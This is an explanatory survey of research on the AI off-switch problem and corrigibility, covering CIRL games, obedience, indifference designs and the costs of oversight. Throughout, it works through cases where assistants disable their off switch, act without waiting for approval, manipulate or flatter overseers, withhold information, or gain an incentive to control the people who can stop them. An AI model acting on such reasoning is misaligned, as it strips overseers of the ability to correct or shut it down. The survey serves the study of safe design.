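The off-switch game is a small case of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what they do. In the cooperative version, the human and the assistant share a single reward, and the assistant has to infer from the human's behaviour what produces it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call this an AI assistance game in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*.

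### What the benefit rests on

In Carey and Everitt's theorem, the human benefits because she is vigilant and the assistant obeys. In the off-switch game, much more depends on the assistant. If it shares her payoff and its probabilities are correct, including its estimate of how often she makes mistakes, it picks the best of its three moves. One of those moves is worth 0, so her average payoff can't fall below 0, however poor her judgment.

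In the server example, installing every update was worth −1.7 on average, and an overseer who stopped only the failed updates got 2.3. An assistant that couldn't see the test reports would wait for her decision as long as she caught more than 42.5 per cent of the failures. If she caught fewer, it would switch itself off and she would get 0, whereas an obedient assistant would install whatever she approved and she would lose on average.

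If the human is rational and the assistant knows it, the assistant's other probabilities can be wrong without harming her. Suppose the action worth +1 or −1 is good in only 30 per cent of cases, but the assistant believes it is good in 60 per cent. The assistant still waits for her decision, she stops the bad cases, and she averages 0.3. If the assistant instead trusts its own judgement more than hers and acts at once, she averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The wrong belief harms her when the assistant has a reason not to wait, and her own errors can give it one.

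### When the human's answers are unreliable

Suppose the human judges rightly with probability r, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6r − 0.4(1 − r) = r − 0.4,

which is at least the 0.2 from acting only if r is at least 0.6. That figure is the same as the assistant's confidence that the action is good. When the possible gain and the possible loss are equally large, an assistant that leans towards acting should wait only for someone who is at least as likely to be right as it is. One that is 99 per cent sure should wait only for a human who is right 99 per cent of the time.

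Sometimes this is what we would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and point out that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. For adults, they assume that errors are rarer when more is at stake. The human approves an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more noise. At β = 1 she is right about 73 per cent of the time in the example, and the assistant waits. At β = 3 she is right about 58 per cent of the time, and it acts. An action worth −20 would get past her about twice in a billion times at β = 1. Most of Anthropic's testers let a clearly dangerous command through, so this may be a generous picture of real overseers.

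Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow her to be right about good actions and bad ones at different rates. Let p be the probability that the action is good, g the average gain if it is, and h the average harm if it isn't. She approves good actions with probability r₁ and refuses bad ones with probability r₂. Waiting is worth

p × r₁ × g − (1 − p) × (1 − r₂) × h,

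and acting at once is better than waiting if

p × (1 − r₁) × g > (1 − p) × r₂ × h.

The assistant has a reason to bypass her if the good she would wrongly block outweighs the harm she would rightly block. If she never blocks a good action, the good lost is zero, so the assistant has no reason to bypass her, however many bad actions she approves.

In the benefit theorem, by contrast, unnecessary refusals never took the human below the acceptable level. An overseer who refuses every bad action and approves only a quarter of the good ones is vigilant, and her caution protects her from an obedient assistant. But in the example, waiting for her is worth 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and acting is worth 0.2, so her caution gives this assistant a reason to disable its switch, and it goes ahead without her.

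Benavoli and colleagues object that Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken human as someone trying to minimise her own utility. This is an odd way to model a mistake, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with only two possible answers the wrong one is always the worse one. A more serious limit is that the formula doesn't account for any link between the size of a gain and the chance of an error. Suppose half of the good actions are worth 1 and half are worth 9, and she wrongly refuses only the ones worth 1. The formula gives half of the possible gain, but she actually gets nine-tenths of it.

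### How few mistakes it takes

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a confident assistant may stop waiting for a human who is almost always right. The assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. It thinks that the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 40. She would like the hotel with probability 0.9, and it would then be worth 45 on average, so waiting for a faultless answer is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, waiting is worth

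0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40 once ε passes about 1.2 per cent. A bad phone line could cause that many errors, and so could a user who lies or deceives herself about what she likes.

Her answer is still informative. At ε = 2 per cent, a refusal leaves only a 16 per cent chance that she would like the hotel. But the hotel is worth 45 on average if she likes it and only −5 if she doesn't, so booking after a refusal is still worth about +2.8. The assistant loses nothing by listening to her and then booking anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had likened waiting to gathering free information, which can't make a rational agent's decisions worse on average. Neth points out that this holds only if the agent can ignore what it learns, and a working off switch removes that freedom.

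The case for letting an assistant overrule a human who is probably mistaken assumes that the assistant's probabilities are correct, in which case she gains on average. But people proposed the off-switch game because nobody knows how to write down exactly what humans want, and Neth argues that giving the assistant a correct prior about what they want is presumably just as hard. An assistant with a strange prior might be confident in a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, and carry it out without asking.

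Neth also argues that the problem remains even if an error rate above 1 per cent is too pessimistic, because for any error rate above zero, the assistant stops waiting at some level of confidence. Designers could try to build an assistant that ignores the possibility of misleading answers, but it would be bad at any task that involves other people's lies, such as the negotiating game Diplomacy. Neth answers the suggestion that such failures would be rare by arguing that people often misreport what they want and that a single failure could be irreversible.

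A separate argument is that free information is not always worth having. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes decisions worse on average, but the proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its probabilities by the standard rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may rationally refuse free information, because the information could mislead it. An agent that allows for some chance of revising its probabilities wrongly may also rationally refuse it, and any real agent should allow for that chance, since following the rule exactly takes too much computation in large problems. An assistant could therefore have a reason not to ask, but the argument doesn't establish how often. The hotel example is more worrying, since it needs only about one wrong answer in eighty.

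Neth concludes that anyone trying to prove that AI systems will defer faces a dilemma. Strong assumptions about the system lead to interesting theorems that may not apply to real systems, while weak assumptions lead to theorems that apply widely but show little. Neth leaves open whether assumptions in between could lead to theorems that are both interesting and widely applicable.

### When there is nothing left to learn

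In the off-switch game, the human answers once. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a repeated version in which she gives an order in every round and the assistant decides whether to follow it. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as how fast or expensive it is. She knows the weights, and the assistant estimates them from her orders so far.

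Milli and colleagues proved that an assistant that acts on its average estimate of the weights does at least as well, in every round, as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the human always gives the best order, so an assistant that always obeys does worse for a human who makes mistakes.

This assistant becomes less obedient as it learns. If its estimates converge on the true weights, it eventually follows only the orders that are best. Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten possible actions and ten features. As the orders accumulated, obedience fell and the advantage over a fully obedient assistant grew. With the most erratic humans, the advantage took longer to appear because their orders revealed less about what they wanted, but it was eventually the largest.

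Alignment researchers call the underlying difficulty the problem of *fully updated deference*. Uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to defer only while the human's answer could still change its mind. That may not be long. Suppose it is 60 per cent sure that an action worth +1 or −1 is good, and she is right 90 per cent of the time. It asks, and she says yes. Its confidence rises to

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93,

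which is higher than her reliability. Suppose she then looks again and tells it to stop. If her second judgement is independent of her first, the two answers cancel out, its confidence returns to 60 per cent, and acting is still worth 0.2. A single approval was enough to remove its reason to keep the off switch working.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the assistant can learn what the human wants only from her decision. If it had other sources of information, they write, it might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide whether to act.

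Their paper also contains a partial reply. An assistant that knows exactly what the human wants may still not know a fact about the world that she knows, so it can learn something from her request to stop. This gives it a reason to defer as long as she knows relevant things that it doesn't. A change in what she wants would have a similar effect, but both models assume that what she wants stays fixed.

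Designers can at least preserve the assistant's uncertainty about what the human wants. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which an assistant learned from 30 of a human's imperfect choices between pairs of options, then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. The assistant sometimes deferred when it kept a range of possible preferences, but never when it kept only its single best estimate of them, as an ordinary neural network would.

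Making the assistant more uncertain than the evidence supports is not a good solution either. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant was most valuable to the human when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the assistant's model is wrong

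To learn from someone's orders, an assistant also needs some idea of what she might care about. Suppose an overseer orders a slow, expensive kind of backup because it keeps customer records private. If her assistant assumes she cares only about high speed and low cost, it can't explain the order, so it treats the order as a mistake and does something else.

Milli and colleagues tested assistants whose models of human preferences included too few features or too many. Assistants with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had simply obeyed. Those with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary at first but eventually gained the full advantage over simple obedience. If designers are unsure what matters to people, it is therefore safer to include too many features than too few.

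The same paper proposes a way to detect missing features. The assistant obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it checks whether an estimate of what the human wants, based on that order alone, would have led it to do as the human asked. If the answer is often no, its model is probably missing features, and it stays obedient. In the simulations, this helped assistants with missing features and did not make the others perform worse in the long run.

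The check works only for an assistant that picks the weights that best fit the orders, because such an assistant follows nearly any first order its model can explain. The theoretically optimal assistant, which also takes its prior into account, lacks this property and is more sensitive to a wrong estimate of how often the human errs. Milli and colleagues conclude that assistants should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

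*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that leaves the assistant no reason to follow the user's orders. A risky action is worth 2 to half of all users and −50 to the other half, and a safe action is worth 1 to everyone. One assistant in ten has a sign error in its code, so it calculates +54 where the true value is −50. This assistant therefore rates the risky action above the safe one for both kinds of user. The user's orders can't change its choice, because it can learn from them only which kind of user she is.

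In 5 per cent of cases, the faulty assistant's user loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if the user gained the maximum of 2 in every other case, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6. Letting the assistant shut itself down doesn't help, because it calculates an expected value of at least 2 for continuing and 0 for stopping. The off-switch theorem doesn't rule this out, because waiting is strictly better only for an assistant that assigns some probability to harm.

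Carey then adds a shutdown routine that overrides the assistant's reasoning. The human orders the safe action, and orders shutdown if the assistant takes the risky path anyway. She now averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty assistant can reach the risky action without passing the point where the routine applies, it does so, and the loss returns.

A defender of CIRL could answer that the assistant should start with a prior broad enough to include the truth. Carey replies that nobody can compute with every possible world and set of values, so designers will have to use shortcuts, which would also have to be free of errors. Carey would prefer a system whose response to a shutdown command depends on one small component that people can verify, instead of on an entire prior and reward model.

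### What CIRL guarantees, and a case where it fails

In Carey and Everitt's terms, CIRL aims at shutdown alignment: the assistant shuts down whenever continuing would be worse, whether or not anyone asks. Their Proposition 18 states that it succeeds under four conditions:

1. By the time of its second decision, the assistant knows what the human values.
2. That decision settles whether it is off.
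3. The human never requests shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. The assistant knows everything that she has observed.

The proof considers a case where a vigilant human would ask for shutdown. The assistant knows her values and what she has seen, so it can infer this. By the third condition, continuing is then no better than stopping. Ignoring exact ties, the assistant decides to stop because it maximises her utility. By the second condition, it is then actually off.

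The third condition rules out the needless requests that the benefit theorem allowed. The first condition is demanding for an approach that starts from uncertainty, because it requires the assistant to have become certain, and correct, about the human's values.

Carey and Everitt also construct a case where CIRL does badly because the assistant misjudges how the human reports her wishes. An operator is equally likely to want option 0, 1 or 2, and the assistant picks one. She reports her wish accurately unless the assistant manipulates her. The assistant gains slightly from manipulating her, and it expects to be able to correct the distorted report. It believes manipulation moves her report up by one, with 2 wrapping round to 0, so it subtracts one from whatever she says. But manipulation moves this operator's report up by two, so the assistant always picks an option she doesn't want.

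Their figures fit a rule in which shutdown (option 0) is worth 0, a correct choice of option 1 or 2 is worth +1, and a wrong one is worth −1. The table omits the small gain from manipulation.

| What she wants | Choice if reports move by one | Utility | Choice if reports move by two | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | +2/3 | | −2/3 |

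The assistant expects slightly more than 2/3, but the operator gets −2/3, which is worse than shutdown. An assistant that left her alone and did as she asked would earn 2/3 with either kind of operator. By relying on its model of her, the CIRL assistant risks a loss of 4/3 for a tiny gain. It is never hostile to her, and it would have made the right choice every time if its model had been correct.

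### Assistants whose goals are settled

Every argument for deference so far depends on the assistant having some doubt. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, examines an assistant that is certain of its goal and its ability to pursue it, and sees no chance that an override would correct an error. People's power to stop such an assistant can only reduce how much of its goal it expects to achieve. In the off-switch game, an assistant certain that its action is worth +1 gets 1 by acting, but only r by waiting for a human who approves with probability r. Clark extends this from a single decision to a standing veto, and argues that almost any settled goal gives the assistant a reason to want that veto used less.

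The argument applies even if the goal is human welfare. That goal rules out destroying humanity but not controlling the few people who can stop the assistant. Suppose a thousand people can stop an assistant that serves eight billion, its goal is the sum of everyone's welfare, and everyone starts out equally well off. Even if controlling the thousand reduced their welfare to nothing, the total would fall by only one part in eight million. Controlling them would serve the assistant's goal if removing their ability to stop it raised the total by more than that.

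Clark's calculation requires the harm to stay with the captured overseers and the goal to add up welfare person by person. Most importantly, it requires the assistant to place no value on the chance that its overseers will catch mistakes. Suppose the assistant thought there was one chance in a million that they would some day prevent an error that cost half of all welfare. Keeping them free to act would then be worth one two-millionth of all welfare, four times as much as the thousand overseers' own welfare. Unlike their own welfare, this value does not shrink as a share of the total when the assistant serves more people.

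Clark accepts that an assistant with genuine, well-calibrated doubt about its objective would prefer to defer to a sufficiently rational human. The paper describes an incentive to weaken the veto but does not predict that an assistant will act on it, since the assistant may find no way of doing so that is worthwhile. Clark says that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are in real systems, and that nobody has tested whether systems with such goals are also sure of their own competence.

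## Private information and the cost of checking

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, so the assistant loses nothing by letting her decide. Real assistants often know things the human doesn't. A coding agent has read the program it proposes to change, and a warehouse robot has sensors its operator can't read. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each side information the other lacks. They found that even a perfectly rational human can then do best with an assistant that sometimes acts without waiting for her.

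### A game in which each side sees part of the situation

The game lasts one round. The true situation S is random, and the human and the assistant each observe something about it. The assistant then acts, switches itself off or waits for the human's answer, as in the original game. Both get a payoff of u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't. Waiting doesn't reduce the payoff, and both sides know the rules, the probabilities and the payoffs. Nayebi adapted this game for his own theorems.

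A pair of policies, one for each side, is *optimal* if no other pair has a higher average payoff. Optimal play therefore works as if the two sides had agreed beforehand how each would respond to anything it might see.

Garber and colleagues first settled the two extreme cases. If the assistant's observation adds nothing to the human's, some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always wait. If the human's observation adds nothing to the assistant's, some optimal pair has the assistant never wait. The original off-switch game belongs to the first case. The surprising results come from games where each side knows something useful that the other doesn't.

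### An assistant that does better by not waiting

Suppose a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
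| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 refuses because she expects −1 from approving, and a user with version 2.0 approves because she expects +2. The average payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs the code for 1.0 immediately and waits only when it has the code for 2.0. The user answers as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. No other pair of policies has as high an average. An average of 2 would require running the code in exactly the two cases where it matches the computer, and neither the assistant nor the user knows enough to ensure that.

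In Carey and Everitt's terms, the assistant that always waits is obedient and its user is vigilant, so by their theorem she benefits. The assistant that runs the old code at once is not obedient, but it gives her 0.75 more on average. In a quarter of cases, however, she loses 1 on an action she had no chance to stop.

An assistant that doesn't wait may also stop instead of acting. If running the old code on version 2.0 caused a loss of more than 3, the assistant would do best to cancel the old code without waiting and to wait only when it has the newer code, for an average payoff of 1.25.

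In this game, optimal play by both sides replaces vigilance. It guarantees the best possible joint payoff, but not that the assistant will defer. It also implies a benefit to the human if shutdown is worth at least zero on average, because an assistant that always switches itself off would provide that value, and the optimal pair can't do worse.

This substitute is demanding because the human has to know the assistant's policy and choose her own to fit it. Garber and colleagues proved that deciding whether any pair of policies reaches a given average payoff is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large game. They also warn that the shared payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about. An assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise an incomplete payoff could harm her.

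### Why better information can reduce waiting

Giving either side better information never lowers the best average payoff. Garber and colleagues count one set of observations as more informative than another if adding suitable noise to the first produces the second. Players with the better observations can add that noise themselves and play as before, so they can always match their old result. Extra messages can't lower the best average payoff either, since the players can ignore them.

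A variant of the file example shows that a human may get less deference when she is better informed. The variant has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user knows only the first digit of her version. If that digit is 1, approving is worth −0.75 on average, so she refuses. If it is 2, she approves. The assistant does best by waiting with both types of code, and the average payoff is (3 + 3) / 6 = 1.

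If she learns the full version number, she can approve on version 1.1 as well. If the assistant still always waited, the average would rise to 7/6. It rises further, to 8/6, if the assistant runs code A at once and waits only with code B, because then the code runs in every case except the one worth −5. They could not have achieved this while she was unable to tell 1.0 from 1.1, so in this example her new knowledge makes possible a better plan with less waiting.

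Making the assistant less informed can have the same effect. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it does best to wait for her unless there are many. If it can't tell some from many, it does best to wait only when there are few. The average payoff falls from 11/6 to 10/6, and the assistant defers less.

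Letting the assistant send a limited number of messages can also make it wait less. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that sees one of three situations, two of them rare. With no way to send messages, it always waits. With two possible messages, it can tell the human which of the rare situations it sees and act at once in the common one. The probability that it waits can then be made as low as one likes. With three messages, it can report exactly what it sees, and it goes back to always waiting. With the payoffs in their example, an assistant that has two messages and always waits can reach the same average, 9.75, as one that acts at once in the common situation. Raising the smallest positive payoff by half breaks this tie in favour of acting, so their conclusion still holds.

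These proofs show only that such games exist, not that better information usually reduces deference. Garber and colleagues leave open how often similar cases arise in practice. A designer can conclude only that informing the overseer, or restricting what the assistant knows, does not guarantee more deference.

### A human who ignores the fact that she was asked

When the assistant waits in some situations and not in others, the human can learn something from whether it waits. In the first file example, a user who gets a question can infer that the assistant has the code for version 2.0. Many people probably wouldn't make this kind of inference, so Garber and colleagues also studied a human who judges only by her own observation.

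Giving the human better information can lower the payoff. Suppose there are three equally likely situations. An action is worth +1 in the first and −4 in the third. In the second, it is worth +2 if the assistant sees a good sign and −3 if it sees a bad one, and the two signs are equally likely in every situation. If the human can tell all three situations apart, she approves the action only in the first, because it is worth −0.5 on average in the second, so the average payoff across all three is 1/3.

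If she can tell only whether she is in the third situation, she approves in the other two because they average +0.25. The assistant can then wait when it sees a good sign and switch itself off when it sees a bad one, which raises the average to 1/2. An assistant that aims to benefit this human therefore has a reason to keep information from her. A human who understood why she was being asked would get 1/2 even with the better information, so the problem is that this human doesn't treat being asked as evidence.

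### A price for every question

The calculations so far subtract nothing for asking. If each question in the first file example reduced the payoff by 1, an assistant that always waited would be worth 1 − 1 = 0, no better than having no assistant. The assistant that asks about only half of its code would still be worth 1.75 − 0.5 = 1.25.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes such costs in a multi-step game. At each step, an existing agent, which the designers can't retrain, proposes an action. A control layer around the agent then chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee.

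| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant acts | Proposed action happens | Proposed action happens |
| Assistant asks | Proposed action happens | Human can replace the action or shut the system down |

The human can intervene only if the assistant asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible, so safety depends on whether the assistant asks.

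Their first theorem concerns an assistant that switches from asking to acting in one situation while the human's policy stays the same. If the switch does not lower the assistant's expected value, it does not lower the human's either. The theorem requires two assumptions about the structure of the game.

First, the game must be a *Markov potential game*. In such a game, there is one function Φ of both policies, and when either side alone changes its policy, that side's value changes by exactly as much as Φ. The human's value is then Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the assistant's policy. Second, that remainder must not fall when the assistant switches from asking to acting. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption. It rules out a human who benefits from being asked in some way that Φ doesn't include.

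The proof is short. The human's policy has not changed, so the change in the assistant's value equals the change in Φ. Therefore

change in human's value = change in assistant's value + change in the remainder.

The theorem supposes that the first term on the right is at least zero, and the ask-burden assumption says the same of the second.

### What the autonomy theorem leaves open

This theorem relies on the link between the two sides' values rather than on the human's vigilance, and it assumes nothing about the human's judgement. It compares acting with asking but doesn't show that either is good for the human.

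In the server example, suppose both sides lose 20 if a failed update goes ahead and 1 whenever the assistant asks. If the overseer would stop the update 40 per cent of the time, asking is worth 0.6 × (−20) − 1 = −13. Acting is worth −20, so the assistant asks. If she would stop it only 4 per cent of the time, asking is worth −20.2, so the assistant acts. The theorem holds, since acting leaves her 0.2 better off than asking would. But she still loses 20, and the assistant could not cancel the update itself.

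The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the human and the assistant the same reward. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the theorem is then straightforward, because anything that raises one side's value also raises the other's. The difficulty is then in choosing a reward that reflects what the human wants.

They also give a version with separate rewards, in which overseeing always shuts the system down and questions reduce only the human's reward. It assumes that letting the proposed action happen is worth at least as much to the human as to the assistant. This rules out an action worth +5 to the assistant and −3 to the human, which is the kind of action people want an off switch for.

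A weaker result holds if the rewards agree only approximately. Suppose each side's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ at each step. If the assistant benefits from switching to acting, the switch can leave the human worse off by at most 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's. At κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 this bound is 200, so it allows a large loss even when the rewards differ only slightly at each step.

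A second theorem, which applies when the human and the AI share a reward, comes closer to a safety guarantee. The designers list the unsafe actions in each situation and set penalties for asking and overseeing. If some pair of policies never leads to a listed action, then the safe pair with the lowest penalties is stable, meaning that neither side can lower the penalties by changing only its own policy without risking a listed action. The guarantee relies on the list and the existence of a safe pair rather than on vigilance. The stable pair avoids the listed harms with as little checking as possible, but it may not avoid harms the designers left off the list.

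The theorem treats safety as a fixed limit on the policies. To get the same result from a finite penalty for violations, Overman and Bayati have to assume that every unsafe pair of policies causes a violation with at least some minimum probability. This assumption excludes policies that fail extremely rarely, which Carey and Everitt used to show that anything less than certainty could be ruinous.

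### Learning when to ask

Overman and Bayati first tested the game in a small grid world. They trained an agent to reach a goal along dirt paths, then put lava in three places on those paths. The simulated overseer could detect lava but had no information about the goal, so it intervened by picking a random action that avoided the lava. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. During training of the two policies, the violation rate fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the intervention rate fell from about 50 to 28 per cent.

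The second test used 144 tasks for agents with access to tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks an assistant to let everyone invited to tonight's party through her smart lock. She doesn't say which emails count as invitations or when the access should end. If the assistant acts alone, there is an 80 per cent chance of a loss of 40 on the first question and a 75 per cent chance of the same loss on the second. Asking and overseeing each carry a loss of 3.

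| Strategy in the smart-lock task | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Never ask | −32 |
| Ask and oversee at every step | about −18 |
| Ask and oversee at the two doubtful steps | 10.5 to 12.6 |

Overman and Bayati give about 21 for the last strategy, but their stated costs imply the lower range in the table. With either figure, constant checking leaves the user worse off than doing nothing, even though it prevents every violation.

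After training, the assistant asked at about 99 per cent of risky steps and the overseer checked nearly all of them. At safe steps both rates were below 4 per cent. Human overseers in earlier experiments did much worse, but the overseer here was a second language model, trained on the same reward as the assistant. The experiment therefore shows that two models can learn when checking is worthwhile. It doesn't test whether a person who checks would notice the problem, because the simulation made every risky step safe once the assistant asked and the overseer checked.

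### When both sides know something and checking costs money

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combined private information with the choice to act or ask. A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which each round brings a new situation, unaffected by earlier actions. Actions therefore have no long-term consequences, which makes it possible to calculate exactly when asking is worthwhile.

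In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Only the robot can sense whether the shelf is sound, and only the operator knows how much she minds an accident. If she minds, a grasp from a sound shelf is worth g = 430 to her on average, and one from a damaged shelf loses her h = 840. The shelf is damaged with probability q = 0.3, and the robot assigns probability b = 0.5 to her being an operator who minds. Asking a question reduces the payoff by 100, overseeing doesn't reduce it, and stopping the grasp is worth 0.

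Suppose first that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged, and that the operator knows this. She then treats a question as a warning and stops the grasp if she minds accidents. Asking saves h minus the cost of overseeing with probability b, so it is worthwhile if b exceeds

b* = cost of asking / (h − cost of overseeing) = 100 / 840 ≈ 0.12.

This threshold doesn't depend on how common damaged shelves are, because the robot already knows about the shelf in front of it. Since b is 0.5, the robot should ask. The average gain over never asking is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

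Now suppose the operator doesn't treat the question as evidence. She expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 from the grasp, so she would approve it even if the robot asked. The robot would pay 100 for nothing, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. She would oversee only if q exceeded

q* = (g + cost of overseeing) / (g + h) = 430 / 1,270 ≈ 0.34.

According to Tong, the avoidable harm occurs when b is above b* but q is no higher than q*. The robot then knows that the grasp is harmful and that a shutdown would be worth its cost, but the operator's confidence makes asking pointless. If overseeing also cost 100, the thresholds would rise to about 0.14 and 0.42.

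For an operator who minds accidents, the results are as follows.

| How she treats a question | Damaged shelf | Sound shelf | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As no evidence | −840 | +430 | +49 |
| As a warning | −100 | +430 | +271 |

The operator in the first row can still count as vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, since she expects +49 from the grasp. Their theorem therefore holds for her even though she misses most of the available benefit.

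Her average result can improve when more shelves are damaged. If 40 per cent were damaged, she would expect −78 from a grasp and would stop it whenever the robot asked. The robot would then ask about damaged shelves, and her average would be 0.6 × 430 − 0.4 × 100 = 218.

In Tong's model, the operator doesn't need to be vigilant because she and the robot share an understanding of what a question means. This works only if the robot doesn't ask too often. If it asked before every grasp, she would learn nothing from a question and would go back to approving based on her +49. The same problem can affect any system whose permission prompts mostly concern safe actions.

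Even with that understanding, the operator and robot are guaranteed only the best joint payoff after costs, which can be worse than shutdown. The robot can't switch itself off, so one of them has to incur the cost of a question before the robot can stop. If 90 per cent of shelves were damaged and the operator almost certainly minded accidents, the best policies would average about 0.1 × 430 − 0.9 × 100 = −47, so she would do better to leave the robot switched off. This can't happen in Garber and colleagues' game, because the assistant can switch itself off at no cost.

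An operator who ignores the meaning of questions may still learn over repeated rounds, if the hazard is a lasting feature of the robot's proposals. Tong considers an operator who takes a question into account only from the next round on. Asking every time there is a hazard is then better than never asking if b exceeds b*/γ, which is about 0.13 at γ = 0.9. The operator could also learn from accidents, since nine in ten hazardous grasps end with a dropped item or a toppled stack. But she loses 840 on average from each such attempt, and Tong leaves open what mixture of asking and learning from experience would be best.

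## Obedience built into the assistant's goals

In the games so far, an assistant waits for the human only if it expects waiting to lead to a better outcome. Designers can instead make obedience part of what the assistant maximises, so that it has a reason to obey even when it thinks the human is wrong. Carey and Everitt tested three such designs against their conditions for the human to benefit: utility indifference, causal indifference and constrained optimisation. Nayebi later proposed a design that ranks waiting for approval above everything else the assistant values.

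### Making the assistant indifferent to requests

Utility indifference and causal indifference both use one reward, R_N, for the normal task and another, R_S, for shutting down after a request. In Carey and Everitt's analysis, R_S is 0 if the assistant is off and −k if it is still on, where the designer chooses k.

Utility indifference is the scheme that led the assistant in the coin example to build an arm to press its own button. After a shutdown request, the assistant receives R_S plus a compensation of

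E[R_N | H = 1] − E[R_S | H = 0].

Its overall score is then simply E[R_N | H = 1], so it makes its first decision as if nobody will ever ask it to stop. (The pseudocode in the paper adds the compensation to R_N instead of R_S. This is apparently a misprint, since the terms would not cancel.)

Causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, has the assistant maximise

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)].

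The assistant looks for a policy that would do well both if somebody set the request to "continue" by hand and if they set it to "shut down". Nothing the assistant does could change a request set by hand, so it has no reason to try, but it does have a reason to prepare for a shutdown request.

Suppose an assistant can build helper programs that ignore shutdown requests, for a task reward of 10, or helpers that obey them, for a reward of 9. Under utility indifference, it builds the helpers that ignore requests because their reward is higher. Causal indifference subtracts k from that reward of 10, so the assistant builds the obedient helpers if k is greater than 1.

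Carey and Everitt prove that, for a suitable k, utility indifference makes the assistant weakly shutdown instructable, which includes obeying every request the overseer actually makes. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. Pursuing the task as if no request will come always leaves the overseer vigilant.
2. After doing so, the assistant is still able to obey.
3. Under every policy, the overseer might give either answer.
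4. Under every policy, shutdown is worth at least zero on average.

Causal indifference gives a stronger result, full shutdown instructability. It requires only that some obedient policy exists and that, under the assistant's best policies, the overseer remains vigilant and shutdown is harmless.

Both proofs therefore assume vigilance. Indifference removes one reason to interfere with the overseer's judgement, but an assistant may have others.

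### An indifferent assistant that manipulates

Carey and Everitt construct a case where both methods fail for this reason. Half of an assistant's users want it to shut down and half want it to continue. They ask for what they want unless the assistant manipulates them, in which case some of those who want it to shut down don't say so.

Manipulation also adds a small amount γ to the assistant's task reward, whatever the person asks. Under causal indifference, the assistant scores 1 for continuing when told to, β for stopping when told to, and γ for manipulating. Its total is 1 + β without manipulation and 1 + β + γ with it, so it manipulates, however small γ is. Under utility indifference, the totals are 1 and 1 + γ, so it also manipulates.

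Afterwards the assistant does exactly as people ask, so obedience holds. But vigilance fails, because some people who want the assistant off don't say so. Each of them gets −4, and the average over everyone is −1/4, which is worse than shutdown.

The assistant in this example is not trying to avoid shutdown. It is like a chatbot that flatters people because flattery earns good ratings, and makes them less critical as a side effect. Indifference can't prevent such side effects, because an indifferent assistant gives no weight to whether they distort the shutdown request.

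### Constrained optimisation and the circularity objection

In constrained optimisation, Carey and Everitt's own design, the designer can choose any reward R, and the assistant maximises R only among policies that satisfy all three conditions for benefit. If any such policy exists, the assistant is shutdown instructable (Proposition 19), because those three conditions are the definition of shutdown instructability.

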